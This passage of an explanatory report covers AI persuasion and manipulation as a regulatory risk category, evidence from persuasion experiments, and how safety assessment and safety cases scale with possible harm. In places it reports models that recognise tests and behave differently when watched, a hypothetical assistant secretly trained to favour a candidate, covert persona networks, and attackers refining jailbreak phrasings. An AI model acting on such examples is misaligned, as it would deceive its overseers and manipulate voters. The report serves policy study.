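| Calls in a fake presidential voice tell people not to vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| A companion app makes a lonely user feel guilty about logging off | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A fact-checker would pass every story the ministry's bots posted, because the manipulation lies in the selection of stories and the false identities. Other cases are harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to guilt as a manipulative cue, but a charity that shows donors a photograph of a hungry child also appeals to guilt, and many people would consider that fair. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

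### Which rules include manipulation

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice as, roughly, the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The category has a basis in the preamble to the EU AI Act, which lists disinformation and threats to democratic values among its examples of systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code describe it as a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act.

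The Act also bans some manipulative practices, whatever kind of AI is involved. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when a practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

EPD (2025), a European network of organisations that support democracy, welcomed the Code's mention of manipulation but called the wording "too vague" to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. Assessors have a similar problem. Emmerson and colleagues ran 18 models through 19 public safety tests, which they grouped under the Code's four specified risks. Seven of the nine developers got their lowest safety score on manipulation. But when the researchers reworded test questions to stop models relying on memorised answers, a human checker found that the manipulation questions were the most likely to lose their original meaning. The low scores may therefore partly reflect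 how hard manipulation is to test.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The company tracks whether somebody could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It said the addition applied its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

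OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the three other categories.

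The 2025 framework also required the risks it tracks to be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because opinions tend to change slowly, and swinging an election would not clearly reach OpenAI's high thresholds for deaths or economic damage.

Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It acknowledged the risk but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as the areas on which developers agree, a list that does not include manipulation.

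California's SB 53 leaves persuasion off its list of dangerous conduct and does not explain why. Adding it would have made little difference, because an influence campaign will rarely kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in a single incident. The law does cover some manipulation for money, but not tricking people out of their votes. Its list includes theft by false pretences, so a model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion on its own initiative could qualify if a court treated the fraud as one incident.

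### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

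The average effect was 9.4 points. With the model, instructions and training that worked best, the estimate was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These figures are averages on a scale of agreement, so they do not show how many people changed sides. A 10-point shift could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 60, or that one person in five moved from 50 to 100 and the rest did not move.

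In these experiments, giving the model personal information added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people have worried that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's personality and fears. Asking it for facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose among the replies of a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as high as one version of GPT-4o. Such a small model can run on a laptop, and a rule that covered only the largest models would miss it.

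The models' factual claims were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to use information. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, though. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, is quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* as saying "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", and telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

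A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

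| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Readers could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

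The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

Neither set of experiments separates manipulation from other persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate them with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group read cards with one-sided information about a policy, an investment or a health supplement. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

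In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while messages that disparaged an outside group were associated with more. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India often responded differently from those in the other two countries.

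These results create a problem for any category based on manipulation. The most effective technique in these experiments is supplying many facts, which good teachers and campaigners also do. A rule against manipulative cues would not address most of the measured effect, and a rule against all persuasive techniques would cover ordinary argument.

### From a survey to an election

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. Before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Rand and other researchers ran trials in which a chatbot argued for one of the candidates. The 2,306 participants in the American trial knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

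Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that talking to the chatbot raised support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising changes people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. The chatbots moved opponents more than existing supporters. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of almost 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. AI may therefore have the most influence on questions that voters have not thought much about.

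The effects fade, but not completely. About a third of the effect in the American trial remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% in the 2025 policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their 2026 experiments had the longest follow-up, at 5 to 10 months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

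Follow-ups of this kind don't show how anyone voted. The participants were paid for their attention, and in the 2026 experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. In a real election, voters would also hear from the other side, their friends and the news.

Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue more generally that there is little evidence that minor stimuli easily sway voters, although many studies have claimed to find such effects on behaviour as well as on survey answers. Their criticism does not refute the AI experiments, because a long conversation about the issue itself is hardly a minor stimulus. It is still a good reason not to assume that a shift on a survey scale will become a shift in votes.

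### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models. The company rated none of them above 2 on a 1-to-6 impact scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The operator used the model to write comments and to decide when each persona should like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

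Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the wider evidence. When the companies investigated, they found few signs that people widely shared the material, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This is reasonable evidence that AI had not yet transformed political propaganda by early 2026.

The evidence has gaps, however. A company can investigate only the campaigns it detects on its own products, and it cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Fact-checkers may not recognise text as AI-generated. Counts of shares and likes suit public posts better than private conversations, which the experiments found most persuasive. In the 2025 study, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A covert campaign that held 10,000 private chats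 with voters could influence them without any of the chats being widely shared.

### The argument for inclusion

The argument for treating persuasive AI as a societal danger has three premises: AI can persuade people, it can do so cheaply on a large scale, and mass persuasion can damage institutions.

The first premise is well supported for people who read what the AI writes. The effects can matter even if they are small and fade, which is the usual objection. A campaign needs them to last only until polling day, and it can repeat the conversation. Small effects can also matter when an election is close, as several recent presidential elections have been. A better objection is that the experiments measured attitudes and small donations, so the effect on votes could be much smaller than the measured effects.

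The second premise is partly right. AI can produce messages and conversations very cheaply, whereas the professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments cost £140 an hour. But Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and AI reduces distribution costs much less.

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates. A campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those switch from one candidate to the other. Those 6,000 people change the gap between the candidates by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points, which would change the result only in an extremely close election.

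Now suppose that half of the voters already use a popular assistant, and that its developer has quietly trained it to favour one candidate. If the same 3% switch, the gap changes by 300,000 votes, or 3 percentage points. The 3% figure is invented and probably too high for people who mostly ask their assistant about recipes and homework. But the example shows that limited exposure is a much stronger objection to worries about campaign chatbots than to worries about assistants that already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second concern in their 2026 study, warning that power could flow to the companies that decide which positions a model will argue for.

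Outsiders could detect a crude bias by asking the assistant the same questions about both candidates. A bias that appeared only in long conversations with undecided voters in a few districts would be much harder to find. An assessor with access to the developer's training data and instructions would have a better chance of finding it.

The third premise has the least direct evidence. Propaganda has helped to destroy democracies, but usually along with violence, economic collapse or control of the press. If rival campaigns all use AI, they may also largely cancel each other out, at least in a contest between two rich parties. That is less likely if one side has a better model. It is also less likely if the aim is to make people distrust the election itself, because a second campaign with the same aim would add to the damage.

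An influence campaign can also harm an institution even if no one proves that it changed votes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. AI's part in the campaign is unclear, as is the number of votes the campaign won. The country still had to hold the election again, and many Romanians who had voted for that candidate felt cheated. The case supports the claim that covert influence can seriously disrupt a democracy, and it shows that some of the disruption can come from the official response.

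Together, the premises are a fairly good reason to assess models with very large audiences more closely, but a weaker reason to treat every persuasive chatbot as a danger to society.

### Whether the category would license control of speech

Persuasion differs from the other dangers in this field because democracy depends on it. Citizens have a right to argue for a tax cut, and to use AI to help, but no right to release nerve gas. If a government can restrict AI for being manipulative, officials may decide that their opponents' arguments are manipulative and their own are public information. They could do this in good faith, because people tend to notice bias more readily in views they dislike.

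In October 2024 a US federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. The law covered some parody and satire as well as fraud. SB 53 could have faced a similar challenge if it had included political manipulation, although nothing in the law indicates that legislators left it out for this reason.

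Supporters of inclusion can reply that a duty to assess a model is not a ban on what it writes. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has to examine the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, and no official approves individual messages. This answers the crudest form of the objection, but a developer inspected for manipulation could easily pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether. Users would then lose a tool for understanding political arguments, even though the law had not prohibited anything.

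That loss could be substantial. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,190 people in which three exchanges with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. A model probably uses the same ability to talk people out of false beliefs with evidence as it does to talk them into false beliefs, so a test of persuasive power alone could not distinguish a useful model from a harmful one.

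Another reply is that without public rules, private companies control the speech. Developers already decide what their assistants will and will not argue, and hundreds of millions of people talk to these assistants every week. Someone who distrusts governments with this power has reason to distrust companies with it too. However, users can leave a biased assistant for a rival more easily than they can leave a biased regulator, though how much this protects them depends on whether they can detect the bias.

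A narrower category, based on a model's conduct rather than the views it expresses, would avoid much of the difficulty. An assessor could test whether a model will pose as a human voter, run a network of fake personas, or pursue a political goal that its developer has hidden from users, all without deciding which side of a debate is right. These tests would cover the ministry's bots and the secretly biased assistant, but not a chatbot that openly argues for a tax.

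The narrower category would also exclude a chatbot that argues openly and accurately, and more persuasively than any human canvasser, for whoever can pay for it. People may reasonably worry about this kind of unequal influence, which rich campaigns have always had. Campaign finance law already deals with who pays for political persuasion, so it seems a better place to address that worry than a law on catastrophic risk.

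## Why greater possible harm calls for deeper assessment

Once regulators decide that a model could disrupt an election or shut down a power grid, they still have to decide how closely to examine it. They can vary how much evidence they demand, how much access assessors get, and how independent those assessors are of the developer. Together, these choices set the level of assessment. The argument for setting it higher when a system could do more harm has two premises:

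1. The worse a harm would be, the lower the probability of it that people should tolerate.
2. The lower a probability is, the more evidence it takes to show that a system achieves it.

If both are true, a system that could do worse harm needs more evidence, and collecting that evidence takes a deeper assessment.

A worse harm has to be less likely partly because each occurrence does more damage. Under HSE's line for chemical sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, which keeps the expected number of deaths the same. Engineers can also learn from a small accident and fix its cause, but few people would accept a dam collapse as a way to find the dam's faults.

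Deeper assessment is also more likely to be worth its cost when the possible harm is greater. Suppose a deep assessment costs $5 million and catches half of all dangerous faults, and a system has a 1% chance of containing one. If the fault would cause $100 million of damage, the assessment prevents an expected $500,000 of damage, which is less than it costs. If the fault would cause $10 billion of damage, the assessment prevents an expected $50 million, ten times its cost, even though the system is no more likely to be faulty.

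### How aviation and industry apply the argument

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. The table shows the limits in *AC 25.1309-1B*, an FAA guide for companies that design airliners.

| Severity | Harm to people on board | Tolerated frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
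| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators derived the strictest figure. Aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 different failures on a large aircraft could cause a fatal accident, so they limited each to a hundredth of that total, or less than one accident per billion flight hours.

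Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at a failure rate of one in a billion, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure. AI systems can accumulate use much faster. A chatbot that held a billion conversations a day and gave a lethal answer in one of every billion would give about one lethal answer a day.

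Aircraft designers have to classify severity before they know how likely a failure is. They consider what would happen if each function failed, and use the answers to decide how much analysis to do. A fairly simple check that a seat-back screen cannot interfere with other equipment or hurt anyone may be enough. When a function is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA wants the rigour of its development process to depend on how bad a failure would be.

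Industrial plants use a similar scheme from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. The scheme grades protective devices by safety integrity level (SIL), according to how rarely they fail when needed. The table gives the bands as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces them, with the risk reduction each provides.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
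|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the AI system at the water plant orders a dangerous dose once in ten years, and the regulator will tolerate dangerous water reaching the town's 50,000 people once in 50,000 years. The limiter on the pump must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If the same AI system served a holiday camp of 50 people, the regulator might tolerate such an accident once in 500 years. A SIL 1 limiter could provide the necessary factor of 50.

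### How many trials it takes

To see why lower probabilities take more evidence, consider a system that passes every test. Suppose it has a probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells a tester nothing about the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

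(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. The table also shows the cost assuming $168 per trial, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated company network.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | $500 million |

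Small tests therefore show much less than people may assume. A model that never misbehaves in 100 trials could still misbehave almost 3% of the time. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the developer then fixes the fault, the tester must start again because, as Daniels and Tudor point out, the results apply only to the version tested. A company that updates its model monthly would have to repeat the tests after each update.

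The strictest safety claims are impractical to verify by testing. Ruling out a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no other information, who has watched a program run for t hours without failing, should expect a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even the weaker standard of a 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without failure.

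Fixing faults as they appear leaves the rare ones in place, because the common ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### When passing the tests proves less

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, argues that test cases must include all the important inputs in proportion to how often they occur. If the water plant's 3,000 trials all used summer readings, they would provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a winter flood.

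Ordinary software can break the assumption of independence too. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would work correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

Attackers make rare failures much more dangerous. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. A tester who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker instead starts with whatever nearly worked and improves it. Once one attacker posts the phrasing online, it could work almost every time for everyone who copies it.

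If a model can recognise tests, its test results can understate how often it attacks in real use. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and never attacks in those. It will attack in only about one test in 10,000, so it has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an attack. If it passes, the tester would conclude that its attack rate is below one in 1,000, when the rate in real use is ten times that limit. More tests of the same kind would not correct the mistake. This is a practical concern, because the newer Claude models in AISI's simulations recognised tests much more often than Mythos 5 did.

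### Evidence beyond testing

An assessor who has run out of useful tests can examine the model's internals, meaning its numerical parameters and the activity they produce as it works. This might show whether a model refused to attack because an attack would hurt someone or because it recognised the test. The method is still limited. Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts the way engineers divide a power network into generators and breakers, whose failure rates they use to calculate the network's reliability.

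Assessors can also examine how the developer built the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include what went into the training data and which behaviour the training rewarded. AISI's investigators lacked access to this kind of evidence when they tried to explain why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

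A good process does not prove that the product is good. If an observer knows only that a developer's methods have succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure next time is still one in 12. They find that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

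Mathematical proof can rule out some faults. But a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Faster and more reliable proofs would not solve this problem. A proof that the limiter blocks every dose above a certain number would not help if somebody had entered the number in the wrong units.

### How a safety case brings the evidence together

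A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The table applies these parts to the water plant and summarises the paper's illustration for a frontier model.

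| Part | AI dosing at the water plant | Public frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the model, at this plant, with the limiter fitted | A model open to anyone with a free account, until its abilities improve beyond a stated margin |
| Objective | Dangerous water reaches the mains less than once in 10,000 years | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
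| Argument | The AI orders a dangerous dose less than once in ten years, the limiter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such orders, and the two fail independently | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | 30 years of river records replayed without a dangerous order, 3,000 limiter tests without a miss, and an inspection for shared parts | Capability tests, attempts by outsiders to draw out dangerous behaviour, and experts' advice on which capabilities would be dangerous |

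The developer normally writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it. Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

The water plant shows how an argument can support a claim that would take too long to test directly. Showing by direct testing that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of accident-free running. The safety case instead relies on two claims that people can test in a reasonable time, plus the claim that the AI and the limiter fail independently. If both read the same acidity sensor, one broken sensor could make both fail. Testing each separately would not reveal this, but an engineer might quickly notice it in the wiring diagram.

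AI developers face the same issue when they use one model to monitor another. If each model misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one in a million. If the second model also misses half of the actions the first one misses, both miss one in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Using several versions helped, but much less than it would have if their errors were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

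The frontier model's safety case has a bigger gap between its evidence and its objective. No capability test could directly establish a yearly probability of one in 10 million, so the case depends almost entirely on whether the experts have identified the right capabilities. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on what tests find just before release, which is a related weakness. They want the argument to begin when development does and continue until the developer withdraws the system.

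### Whether AI companies tolerate too much risk

Khlaaf and West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, object to letting AI companies choose the tolerated probability. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that companies and AI safety organisations have set weaker thresholds than those for nuclear and defence systems, and have used an alleged arms race with China to justify them. They call this "safety revisionism" because it keeps terms such as "safety case" but drops much of what engineers mean by them.

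Khlaaf and West mainly compare AI companies' approach to risk with that of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, that means 34,000 deaths a year at the limit and about three at the target. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies, by contrast, promise their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but define neither the catastrophe nor its acceptable probability.

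The criticism about missing numbers is largely right. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, for example, gives a number of deaths but no maximum acceptable probability. A safety case needs a target set before testing, because a company that can choose the target after seeing the results can always pass.

It is harder to show that the thresholds are lower than those for nuclear power, because missing thresholds can't be compared. The numbers AI researchers have suggested can be strict. If HSE's line for chemical sites were extended to accidents with 1,000 deaths, it would allow one every 100,000 years. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that is 100 times stricter, but no company has to meet it.

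Khlaaf and West also argue that safety depends on what a system is for, so nobody can assess it in general. A good score on a set of puzzles wouldn't show that a model can safely choose military targets. Their argument is convincing for a system with a defined job, but less so for a public chatbot, whose developer cannot list every use in advance. Assessing only specified uses would miss a request for help with a nerve agent, so a regulator probably needs both general and use-specific assessments.

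### If severity counts and likelihood doesn't

A regulator who looked only at severity could waste a lot of effort. Suppose one system has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of killing 10,000 people, and another has a one-in-100 chance per year of killing ten. The expected deaths are 0.00001 a year for the first system and 0.1 for the second. If the regulator knew these figures, spending the whole budget on the first system would be a serious mistake.

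The problem becomes extreme when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity would then appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would outweigh everything else. They suggest applying the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This helps only if people put a finite value on the catastrophe, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

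A better answer to the objection is to assess in stages. Severity is usually easier to judge than likelihood at the start, so it is a sensible guide to how deep the first check should be. If an early check shows that the harm could not realistically occur, the assessor can stop. The objection therefore applies to a rule requiring the full assessment whatever the early stages find, but not to using severity to decide where to start.

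### If nobody can measure the failure rate

Some engineers reject failure rates for software. Metal parts corrode and wear out, so failures across large numbers of them are fairly predictable. Software doesn't wear out, and Daniels and Tudor argue that statistical methods borrowed from hardware make it look more reliable than it is. They point out that the main aviation software standard, DO-178C, excludes failure rates for software, although parts of IEC 61508 allow them.

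Wisakanto and colleagues note further difficulties in assessing advanced AI systems, which have little history of failures to learn from, can change with each update, and may fail in ways their designers never considered. They propose estimating likelihood and severity only to the nearest order of magnitude and recording the reasons. For example, an assessor might put the yearly chance of an attack between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, which is precise enough to distinguish it from one in a million if the reasons are good.

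This objection damages the simple version of the argument, in which an assessor just runs more trials as the harm gets worse, but does much less damage to the conclusion that greater possible harm calls for deeper assessment. If testing cannot establish a low failure rate, a developer who wants to release a dangerous system needs other evidence, and internals, records and independent barriers all take longer to examine than a test score. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that as direct measurement becomes impossible, assessors have to rely on similar systems, then on theory, and finally on analogy.

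It is possible that no amount of evidence will be enough. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate the highest levels of reliability for complex software, and Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing alone cannot validate that reliability in aircraft software, for example. In that case, it is sensible to reduce the harm a failure could cause. The water company could limit the AI to advising an operator for the first year, or fit a pump too small to deliver a lethal dose. Barrett and colleagues also recommend gradual deployment so that people can learn about a system before they depend on it.

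### False confidence

A deep assessment can make people less careful. Suppose the dosing AI used to order a dangerous dose every ten years, and the limiter stopped all but one in 1,000, so one reached the town every 10,000 years. The AI then passes a deep assessment, and the owner concludes that it will order a dangerous dose only once in 20,000 years and removes the limiter to save on maintenance. If the true figure is once in 100 years, the town is now 100 times more exposed than before.

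Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Engineers call the worst examples "paper safety", meaning documents that justify a decision somebody has already made. A developer who has spent $1 billion on a model has an obvious motive to write that kind of safety case.

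Barrett and colleagues worry that AI makes this easier, because it can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose assessing the decision-maker as well as the document. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to predict what the system will do, challenge it, and revise it when the facts change. For example, an executive who couldn't say what would happen if the acidity sensor broke would not be ready to approve the dosing system.

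Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but did not try the tests on real decision-makers. Independent reviewers with the power to reject a case are a more familiar protection, and the danger of false confidence is a good reason to require them. That danger is a weak reason to prefer a shallow assessment, because 100 successful trials could just as easily make an owner confident enough to remove the limiter.

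## What assessment current rules require of each category

Most current rules leave the checking to the organisation that builds or uses an AI system. They differ in what that organisation has to check, who else sees the results, and what happens after a failure.

To compare them, imagine a frontier model whose developer earns $30 billion a year. Grid operators buy access to the model and connect it to the switches on their high-voltage lines so it can reroute power when a line is overloaded. During a storm, the model makes a bad decision and disconnects the wrong lines. Two million people lose power for three days, and four of them die because their medical equipment stops. Nobody has attacked the grid, and the model has not escaped anyone's control.

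### Federal agencies check their own AI

Suppose one of the operators is a US federal agency that sells hydroelectric power. Under M-24-10, the agency had to presume the system was safety-impacting, because the memorandum's list included the safety-critical functions of power grids. Before using it, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefits, the ways it could fail, the people a failure would hurt, and the quality of the data. It also had to test the system's performance in a real-world context.

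Officials who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to review the assessment and the test results and decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. These officials could work for the agency that wanted to use the system, so their review was not necessarily independent of it.

Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, and train the staff who worked with it. Where nobody could intervene in time, the system needed a fail-safe, which is important on a grid because an overload can spread within seconds. If the risks were unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system as soon as practicable.

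M-25-21 kept most of these practices for high-impact AI and gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt them.

| Practice | Safety-impacting AI (M-24-10) | High-impact AI (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and a named official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | In a real-world context | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | By officials not directly involved in development | Much the same |
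| Human review during use | At least once a year | "Periodic" |
| Staff training, human oversight and fail-safes | Required | Required |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | No longer a minimum practice |
| Appeals, and feedback from users and the public | Only for rights-impacting AI | Required where appropriate |
| If the agency does not comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |

The safety practices therefore changed less than the definition did under the new administration. The main relaxation is an exemption for pilot projects that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. Under this exemption, the power agency could connect the model to one rural substation for a few months without completing every practice.

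Under both memoranda, the agency has a limited view of a model it buys from a private company. If the agency cannot get the code, the model or the data, M-25-21 lets it test the model by sending inputs and observing the outputs. The agency could replay ten years of storms this way and learn a lot about how the model handles overloads, but it could not find out what behaviour the developer rewarded in training.

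After the blackout, the agency would have to fix the system or disconnect it. Neither memorandum provides for a fine, and neither places duties on the developer, although the agency's contract might.

### State laws rely on published promises

California's SB 53 applies to the developer because of the model's training compute and the company's revenue, so the duties would exist even if no grid operator had bought the model. The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

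Some information goes only to the state. The developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

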